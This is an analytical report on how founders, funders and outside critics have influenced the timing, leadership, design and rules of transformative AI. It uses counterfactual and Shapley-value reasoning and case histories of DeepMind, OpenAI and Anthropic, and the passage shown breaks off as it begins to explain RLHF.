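# How Builders and Outside Critics Shape the Course of Transformative AI

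## What builders and outside critics are, and how their influence can be compared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Builders and outside critics both try to influence how it arrives. Builders found, fund or run the organisations that develop AI systems and products. Outside critics analyse, warn about or contest the risks and harms of AI without developing the systems themselves. They include academics who audit products, evaluators, campaigners and writers. People have long argued about which group has more influence on technology, and the question is hard to settle for AI too, because nobody can rerun history without a particular builder or critic.

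The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", which describe what a system can do. Because readers kept underestimating the size of the change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The jump after the industrial revolution is far larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

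Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, nobody can be sure that a system is transformative until the transition is under way. In the meantime, people can study the trajectory of AI development, meaning how fast it goes, who leads, how developers design their systems and what rules bind them.

### People who belong to both groups

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, which it could do only because OpenAI gave it access. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then became one of the better-known critics of the leading AI companies.

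People also move the other way. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects, then announced he was leaving for Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded, "You are a traitor," according to Fortune, which describes Epoch as an industry watchdog.

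This report classifies acts by the person's role at the time, whatever their sympathies. An act is a builder's if the person was founding, funding or running an AI developer, and a critic's if they were commenting on or contesting AI from outside one. Altman's signature is therefore a builder's act, even though he was signing a warning. An evaluator that depends on a company for access or money is still a critic, because it does not develop the model, but that dependence may limit what it feels free to publish. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, which counts as a critic's act even though it helped an AI developer.

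A drawback of the rule is that if a founder adopts a safeguard after years of reading critics, the act counts as the founder's even though some of the influence came from the critics. The channel, or the route by which an actor changes the trajectory, therefore matters. It can be a product release, an audit, a law, an election, or sometimes a conversation.

### Four things an actor can change

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted papers for nearly the same invention, the telephone. Bell's lawyer applied for a patent, and Gray's lodged a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) reports that Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time, but someone else would have received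 the patent. Bell therefore had almost no influence on *timing* but a large influence on *who leads*.

A third dimension is *design and safeguards*, meaning what kind of system people get and with what protections. Electricity is a parallel case. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that governments and investors funded renewable energy long before it could compete with coal and oil, and supported it until it could. The world would have had electricity anyway, but their money changed how the world generates it.

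The last dimension is *binding rules*. A rule changes the trajectory only if it changes what developers do, and some rules don't. In the 1990s, for example, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted government back doors, but Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

The four dimensions have no common unit, and one actor can have conflicting effects on them. A founder who cares about safety may produce better safeguards but also bring powerful systems forward by adding another competitor. Two people could agree on every fact about that founder and still disagree about whether the influence was good, because one fears speed most and the other fears bad design most. The question of who matters more can therefore be answered only for a specified dimension.

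### Three views of who steers technology

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks builders drive history. He argued this in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster David Senra, which The a16z Show ran as *Marc Andreessen on the Mindset of Great Founders*. According to an unofficial transcript, Versolexis' *The World Is More Malleable Than You Think*, he called the founder the "core engine of progress" and said that without people like those he backs there would be nothing but stagnation.

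Beneath the bravado, Andreessen is in effect arguing that founders are hard to replace. He takes from James Burnham, a political writer of the 1940s, a distinction between companies run by their founders and companies run by professional managers. Burnham expected managers to take over because large systems need people trained to run them. Andreessen answers that managers cope well while the product stays the same and badly once it changes. His example is the rocket industry, which assumed for decades that a rocket flies only once, until SpaceX began landing its rockets. Under a competent manager, by this argument, the reusable rocket would have come much later or not at all.

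Andreessen has little patience for critics. *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that a16z published in 2023, borrows the distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely want a reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, and counts paid AI-risk experts among the Bootleggers. But he also says that the Bootleggers tend to win, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only founders matter. The same essay describes AI as maths and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and predicts that it will be everywhere. If that is right, any single founder is easier to replace than the interview suggests. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) has the same tension, because it calls people the masters of technology but also celebrates a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that spirals upward without end. Much of his writing is economic determinism, even though it presents individuals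 as heroes.

According to the second view, AI is steered by institutions and the people who put pressure on them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp locate the future of AI "in parliaments, workplaces, and communities". They object most to claims that superintelligence is inevitable, because policymakers who accept them will treat it as a constraint on all their other decisions rather than an outcome they might promote or avoid.

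Something like this seems to have happened in the US Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses repeatedly described AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." According to the paper, the logic of inevitability shaped how senators understood their own job. The transcripts show that the witness and the senator shared an idea, but they cannot show that the senator got it from the witness, since he may simply have judged that a pause lacked the votes.

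Critics can narrow the options too. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that people who warn of extinction and some critical scholars also treat AI's course as fixed. The former then push for centralised control, while the latter come to see reform as futile. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises scenarios in which society slides into an AI catastrophe with hardly any resistance, because real societies contain conflict that changes the path.

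This second view is weakest when it infers effect from access. Müller and Spielkamp report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call this a direct channel of influence, and it may be one, but they name no policy that changed because of it.

On the third view, neither group matters much. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Societies also develop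 similarly in isolation. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found street grids, irrigation, currency and tax officials. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

They address the obvious counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, and that nobody has cloned humans because the advantage would take decades or centuries to arrive. But they expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

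Drago replies with examples of technologies that societies could have used but didn't. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two millennia. His best point is that no case could refute the theory if every technology that arrives counts as having offered a decisive advantage and every one that doesn't arrive counts as not having offered it. He adds that AI came early through choices that were not obviously profitable. Google published the design behind today's language models, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people there did not expect it to succeed.

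These were real choices, but Drago's conclusion that they brought general intelligence decades closer is a guess, since he does not show what other laboratories would have done. The two-year gap before GPT-4 has a similar flaw as evidence for the other side. It occurred in a world where Google published and OpenAI existed, so it does not show how long the gap would have been without them.

The disagreement is also narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that anyone can forgo it altogether. Timing, leadership, safeguards and rules, which together make up the trajectory, therefore remain partly open. Someone can believe that transformative AI is inevitable and still think it matters a great deal whether it comes in five years or fifteen, and who builds it.

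The people and groups making these arguments may have a stake in them. Andreessen invests in founders, and AlgorithmWatch campaigns for regulation. The Mechanize essay ends with a recruitment notice, and Drago, who accuses its authors of using inevitability to escape blame, co-founded a start-up of his own. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to want better evidence than testimony from those involved.

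### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) writes it as a subtraction:

influence of A = value of the world with A − value of the world without A

Almost all the difficulty is in the second term, because if a person were removed, other people would react and some of what that person did would still get done. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing.

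Suppose a company releases an AI product that hundreds of millions of people take up, and a rival would have released an equivalent eight months later. The company's influence on timing is eight months. This measure leaves out the product's total effect, which may be enormous, because nearly all of it would have happened anyway. Influence on other dimensions, such as design and leadership, has to be compared separately with what the rival would have done. If the rival would have shipped weaker safeguards or dominated the market for a decade, the company had a large influence on design or leadership despite its modest influence on timing. If the early release sets off a race, later products also arrive sooner, and eight months is too low an estimate.

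Nobody knows the rival's date for certain, so the estimate has to be an average over possible dates. If the rival was equally likely to have needed eight months or 24, the expected influence is 16 months. People seem to judge moral responsibility in a similar way. *If not me, then who?*, by Wu and Gerstenberg, proposes a model of how people hold others responsible, which simulates alternative scenarios to find how likely the outcome was to differ if someone else had been in the person's place.

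The argument that "someone else would have done it" is easy to misuse. The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much to popularise it with the example of a surgeon. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations seems to save a hundred lives, but if she had chosen another career, somebody else would probably have held the post and saved many of the same patients. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity apologised for having presented this too simply. An employer who loses its first choice may find nobody, or only someone much worse. The person who would have taken the job does something else, which has its own effects. And even if half of a large effect would have happened anyway, the other half is still large.

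The same reasoning applies to AI. If a founder had never started a laboratory, many of the researchers who joined it would have worked for a competitor and sped up its progress. The claim that a founder was replaceable needs evidence just as much as the claim that she was indispensable. 80,000 Hours observes that it is still wrong to shoot a man whom a hitman is about to shoot, so a founder can be replaceable and still be to blame for what she did.

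### Why credit does not add up

Suppose a critic introduces a founder to an investor, the founder builds a company with the money, and together they bring AI forward by 12 months. If neither contribution would have achieved anything alone, the critic and the founder each have a counterfactual influence of 12 months, because without either of them there would be no company. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 24 months, twice the actual change.

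The opposite error is just as easy to make. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Without either one, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero, as Sempere points out, and by that measure nobody is responsible for calculus. He gives a similar example with the language model GPT-2. If ten people each release a copy of a harmful model, and the first copy does all the damage, each of the ten can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them.

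The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result among the actors so that their shares add up to the whole. Each actor's share is the amount their arrival adds to what those already present could achieve, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In the case of the founder and the critic, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 12 months. Each arrives first in one of the two possible orders, so each is credited with an average of six months.

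For any number of actors *n*, with *v*(*S*) standing for what a group *S* achieves by itself, the share of actor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves *i* out. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds. No other formula meets four conditions together: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable actors get equal shares, an actor who never makes a difference gets nothing, and shares from separate projects can simply be added.

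Replaceability affects the Shapley shares through *v*. Suppose the founder was persuasive enough to find other money without the introduction, though more slowly, and would still have brought AI forward by nine months. The critic's counterfactual influence falls to three months, while the founder's stays at 12. The critic's Shapley share falls from six months to one and a half, and the founder's rises to ten and a half. The split therefore depends heavily on whether the founder had another route to an investor.

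Shapley shares also have a weakness, which is that they depend on how finely one divides the actors. If the investor counts as a third indispensable party, the critic, founder and investor get four months each, though the critic's conduct hasn't changed. Sempere finds the same problem in a vaccination programme, where splitting a government into ten agencies reduces a charity's share from 250,000 people to about 45,000.

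Counterfactual influence is the right measure for working out what would have changed if a critic or founder had been absent. It is also the better guide for someone deciding what to do when the other party has already committed. Shapley shares are for dividing credit or blame afterwards. It is a mistake for each side to quote its own counterfactual influence as if it were a share, because both can then claim full credit for the same outcome.

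### Kinds of evidence

No one ever observes the world without the actor. Each method of research finds a stand-in for it.

Documents and testimony, such as emails, court exhibits, minutes and interviews, are the best evidence of the channel through which influence travelled. They can establish who met whom, what a decision-maker had read, and in what order things happened. They are also good for refuting claims of influence, for example by showing that a company made its decision before the critic published. They are poor evidence of how large an influence was. Participants also remember their own part best, and some have a reputation or a legal case to protect.

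A before-and-after comparison with a control group can estimate the size of critics' influence. Suppose critics publicise the faults of one company's product and its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the rate at a similar company they didn't mention falls from 20% to 15%. The first company improved by 15 percentage points, but five of those appear to be general industry progress, so the estimated effect of the publicity is ten points. The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products allows this kind of comparison. Such an estimate assumes that the two companies would otherwise have improved at the same pace. It will be too low if the second company also fixed its product in response to the criticism, because part of the critics' influence is then counted as ordinary progress.

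Natural experiments are events outside the researcher's control that remove or add an actor almost by chance. The standard example is the sudden death of a chief executive. Companies often dismiss leaders when the company is doing badly, which makes it hard to separate the leader's effect from existing problems, but sudden deaths happen at good and bad firms alike. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a leader matters to a company by comparing many firms that lost leaders this way with firms that kept theirs. The result is an average for companies that already exist, so it does not show what would have happened if one particular founder had never started, or how much of the loss rivals made up.

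Comparing countries comes closest to testing determinism. If technology and economics determine everything, countries with similar wealth and knowledge should end up with similar technologies whatever their critics and parliaments do. If they diverge, something else influenced the outcome. But countries differ in many ways at once, so it is seldom clear which difference was responsible. They also copy each other. For example, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. Comparison is harder still for the most advanced AI because so few countries have companies capable of building it.

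## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time. People who feared superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, helped to start all three. Some were founders, and others were writers, academics and donors who built no AI but supplied ideas, introductions and money. If these outsiders' contributions were hard to replace, outside critics have had a very large influence on AI, but not the kind they wanted.

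### DeepMind and its first investor

Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind to build it. He ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by considering what might follow if machines surpassed human intelligence. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. DeepMind was about a year old by then, so he evidently did not see the danger as a reason to stay out of the field.

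*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, describes how DeepMind got its first money. In 2010, when few people were interested in AI, Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. All three had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Thiel also donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, as Landau-Taylor (2025) points out in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Hassabis and Thiel therefore both already had ties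 to a circle that formed around worry about AI.

Hassabis struggled to raise money. Tremendous (2026), an angel investor's blog, quotes him recalling that finding the first funding "was very hard". But Thiel was not his only prospect. David Gammon, another angel investor, was ready to back the company in 2010 if Hassabis and Suleyman could first explain it to his wife and three sons, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which takes the story from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. It is unclear how much Gammon would have invested, so he may not have been able to pay for the same team. Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel looks easier to replace than Thiel's money, because Hassabis prepared for a year for that meeting and would probably have found another way to get it.

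*Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. By then deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to work. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto published a network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early, and Google outbid Microsoft and the Chinese internet company Baidu at $44 million.

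An AGI company that failed to raise money in 2010 could therefore have tried again in 2013, in a far better market. Losing Thiel might have delayed DeepMind by two or three years, assuming its founders stayed together that long without pay.

Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to work on AI risk, a critical early investor. Tallinn corrected a similar claim in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined the two later ones and ended up with about 1% of the company. Fear of AI more clearly motivated Elon Musk's investment. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists. Musk had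 not considered this, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology.

The founders' worries also shaped the terms of DeepMind's sale. They insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a larger payout but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million. Turning down the extra money is good evidence that they meant what they said. It is less clear that the safeguards had any effect. The ethics board first met in August 2015, at SpaceX, and Metz and colleagues mention no decision that it changed.

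### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's founding became public through a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded the company in 2015. He accused fellow co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning a shared promise to run it as a nonprofit for the good of humanity. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May.

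The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates for the three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Under the verdict form, they answered only the questions about the time limit, The Decoder (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's own conduct barred his claims, as OpenAI argued. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

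The emails matter more to the history of the founding than the verdict does. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order, beginning on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he had concluded that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", a nonprofit that would pay its researchers as if they worked at a start-up. In June he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

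At the trial, Musk gave a different account of OpenAI's origin. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Page, the co-founder of Google, had used the word for someone who cares more about humans than about digital minds. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If that date is right, the insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve but didn't give anyone the idea, because Altman had proposed the laboratory two months earlier and Musk had already said yes.

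Musk's testimony in 2026 also gives him a larger part in the choice of OpenAI's legal form than his own emails do. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he told jurors OpenAI began as a nonprofit because he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to control the technology. But it was Altman who proposed a nonprofit in May 2015. In November Musk objected that the structure did not seem optimal, and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He may still have cared about safety.

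The fear of Google is well documented. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy would be really bad news. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that DeepMind would create something like a real mind within two or three years. To rebut Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails, including a September 2017 message from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students in 2012 and by then OpenAI's leading scientist. They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and refused to give Musk control of OpenAI for the same reason. Musk left in February 2018.

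Critics had supplied part of this picture of the future. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and each met him at least once in 2015, according to a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*. Landau-Taylor adds that Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they helped to found OpenAI, at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. But the emails are mostly about who would control a powerful AI, and a rival of Google could have worried about that without reading any philosophy. The critics' ideas probably explain why OpenAI's founders aimed at general intelligence and set it up as a charity, but they are less needed to explain why rich people in Silicon Valley wanted their own AI laboratory in 2015.

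A new AI laboratory competes for researchers and draws in money, which can change how soon the technology arrives. Altman's reasoning, at least as he set it out in May 2015, left this out. He assumed that AI was coming regardless, so founding a laboratory would change only who led. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI responded by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

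Most of these researchers would have worked on AI anyway. According to Brockman's February 2016 notes on pay, one member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and another had an offer from DeepMind. OpenAI moved talent from one employer to another, so it added less to the field's total effort than one might infer from its payroll.

Critics also sent the founders objections. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post arguing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because "Open" meant that everyone should share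 the benefits and did not oblige OpenAI to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". The founders had clearly understood the objection, but the exchange doesn't show whether it changed Sutskever's mind or only prompted him to write down what he already thought.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he initially pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Other donors gave more than $90 million, by OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024). Musk also helped to recruit Sutskever, and testified that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone. That may have been true in 2016, when Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, but it was no longer true by the time Altman ran into Nadella at a conference after Musk's departure and began the talks that led to a $1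 billion deal in 2019.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

According to Landau-Taylor, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Funding an AI developer counts as building, even though Open Philanthropy's interest in AI came largely from concern about its risks.

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. If the donations that Fortune reported include it, it made up a little over a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000. He expected this to cost $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. The grant could have paid for all of that with about $12 million left over. In September Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying.

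But OpenAI could have raised money elsewhere. In January 2018 Brockman reported that donors were interested and that there was a "very large appetite" among investors. By the end of that year the amounts under discussion were much larger than Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and Microsoft's investment in 2019 was more than 30 times the size of the grant. Without the grant, OpenAI would have been less likely to close than to turn to investors earlier. The grant may therefore have delayed OpenAI's move towards profit by some months, with little effect on when it built powerful models.

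The board seat outlasted the funding. When Karnofsky resigned, Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place, and she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Anthropic grew out of a split inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was leading OpenAI's work on large language models, including GPT-3. He thought the Microsoft deal was taking the company in too commercial a direction. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. The attempt failed, and they left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists set up Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls.

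The network of people concerned about AI risk also supplied staff and money to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and co-founder, is married to Karnofsky, which is why he gave up his seat at OpenAI. Landau-Taylor writes that Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism. Police arrested Bankman-Fried for fraud in 2022.

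Anthropic's existence depended more on beliefs about safety than DeepMind's or OpenAI's did. Its founders already had jobs at OpenAI, a leading laboratory with Microsoft's money and computers behind it. They tried to change how OpenAI was run before they left, which suggests they didn't leave just to get rich or to be in charge. Without their convictions, many of them would probably have stayed.

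The split's effect on when AI arrives is much harder to judge than its effect on who leads and on which safety practices a leading company could adopt. OpenAI lost some of the people who had built GPT-3, but still released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public chatbot. Amazon and Google invested $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and some of that money probably would not otherwise have gone into frontier models. The split may have slowed progress a little in 2021 and sped it up from 2023.

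### Landau-Taylor's case that fear sped up AI

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, accuses people who feared AI of helping to bring these events about. By his account, they spent two decades telling anyone who would listen that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful. Many listeners believed both claims and decided to build it. The movement then introduced founders to investors, donated money, and trained researchers whom the companies hired. From 2015 its leaders invited heads of AI laboratories to recruit at effective altruism conferences, and they did not speak publicly against the laboratories until 2022. Some have since said they regret helping to launch the laboratories.

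He also thinks they could have foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why raising awareness would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought the outcome plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. He now expects governments to repeat the pattern, with officials who become convinced that AI will decide the future funding it for military purposes rather than restraining it.

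Landau-Taylor argues that the movement failed by its own standards. He does not accuse anyone of dooming humanity, since he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He is largely right about the founders' motives and their contact with the movement, since the emails and interviews show that they took superintelligence seriously partly because of people who feared it. But to show that the movement accelerated AI, he would need to say when others would have done the same work, and he does not. He asks who has accelerated AI more than the "AI Doomers", as he calls them. Obvious candidates are Hinton's group, which made deep learning work, and Google, which paid for much of what followed.

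Sutskever's emails show how far ahead he thought Google was. In July 2017 he estimated that Google Brain, a research group separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000 GPUs, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, the system that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Sutskever thought that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along but needed better hardware. He wrote that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough of it. If he was right, the three companies' founders were early to something that chips would have made possible for others within a few years.

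Seventeen months earlier, in February 2016, he had instead told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce those ideas, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less. AlphaGo's victory a month later supports this earlier view, because most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years. A company that owns 100,000 GPUs can also use them for many small experiments. Someone has to decide to use them for one very large model, and people who believe that general intelligence is within reach are more likely to do so. So Google's hardware makes it likely that powerful AI was coming, but we can infer little from it about whether Google would have built it as early without DeepMind and OpenAI to compete with.

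Others in the AI safety movement disagree with Landau-Taylor. If nobody had warned about superintelligence and none of the three companies existed, they argue, large technology firms would still have used neural networks for translation, search and customer service, but more slowly and with less publicity. Eventually someone would have noticed that much larger models work much better. By then chips would have been cheaper and more plentiful, so developers could have scaled up very quickly, in companies where nobody was thinking about loss of control. On this view, the movement made AI arrive sooner but also made the transition slower and better prepared.

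This scenario is hypothetical, and its most doubtful assumption is that the chips would have existed anyway. Manufacturers make so many advanced AI chips in large part because AI companies want them. With fewer AI companies, there might have been less hardware too, and the later surge would then have been weaker. Still, the scenario shows a gap in Landau-Taylor's argument, which compares the actual world with one in which AI simply comes later. A world without these founders would have differed in other ways, perhaps including how much developers knew about the risks when the technology arrived.

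They might have known very little. The movement that Landau-Taylor criticises also produced much of the field of AI safety research, and safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed methods that companies now use to control their models. He overlooks this work when he argues that delay is useless. He reasons that a few more years would help only if governments became more competent, and he thinks they are becoming less so. But many people want delay to allow time for technical research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. By that standard, the loss from acceleration is the safety research that nobody had time to do, and it has to be weighed against the research that would not exist if the movement had kept quiet.

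### What an estimate in months would require

Estimating how much an actor sped up AI requires a milestone, such as the first language model as capable as GPT-4, because "AI" did not arrive on a particular day. The estimate is the average delay in reaching that milestone across all the ways events might have gone without the actor, weighted by their probability.

An example with invented numbers shows how to estimate the effect of Thiel's investment in DeepMind. It assumes a 60% chance that, without Thiel, Hassabis would have found similar money at once, with no delay to the milestone. It also assumes a 30% chance that DeepMind would have started later, delaying the milestone by four months, and a 10% chance that it would never have started, delaying the milestone by 18 months. The expected acceleration is 0 + 1.2 + 1.8, or three months. If the chance that DeepMind would never have started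 is 20% and the chance of no delay is 50%, the estimate rises to 4.8 months. In both cases, more than half of the estimate comes from the least likely outcome, which is also the one historians know least about.

Separate estimates of the three companies' effects on timing would overlap, because OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind and its owner, Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had never existed, Musk and Altman would still have worried about Google Brain, but they might have worried less or started later. DeepMind's early backers therefore share responsibility for some of OpenAI's effect on timing, and Yudkowsky for a little of it, because he made an introduction.

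Some of the evidence already exists. The trial exhibits include plans for buying computers and salary offers, which show where OpenAI's recruits would otherwise have worked. DeepMind's fundraising records from 2010 would show who else offered to invest, and how much. The largest gap in the evidence is at Google. Its internal budgets for AI research, before and after it bought DeepMind and again after OpenAI's launch, would show whether it was already planning to spend as much as it did or was responding to competitors. Researchers would also need to know when Google's staff first proposed training very large language models, and what their managers told them.

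## Training from human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. With only this training, it may respond to a question with five more questions, as a web page might. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further, towards outputs that people prefer. Researchers who feared losing control of AI developed the method at OpenAI from 2017. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF and set off a race among the largest technology firms. These researchers were builders, though many of them worked there because of concerns that critics shared. How much they sped up AI depends on how much their method contributed to ChatGPT, and on how soon somebody else would have released something similar.

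### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and had them write good answers to some 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a preliminary stage called supervised fine-tuning.

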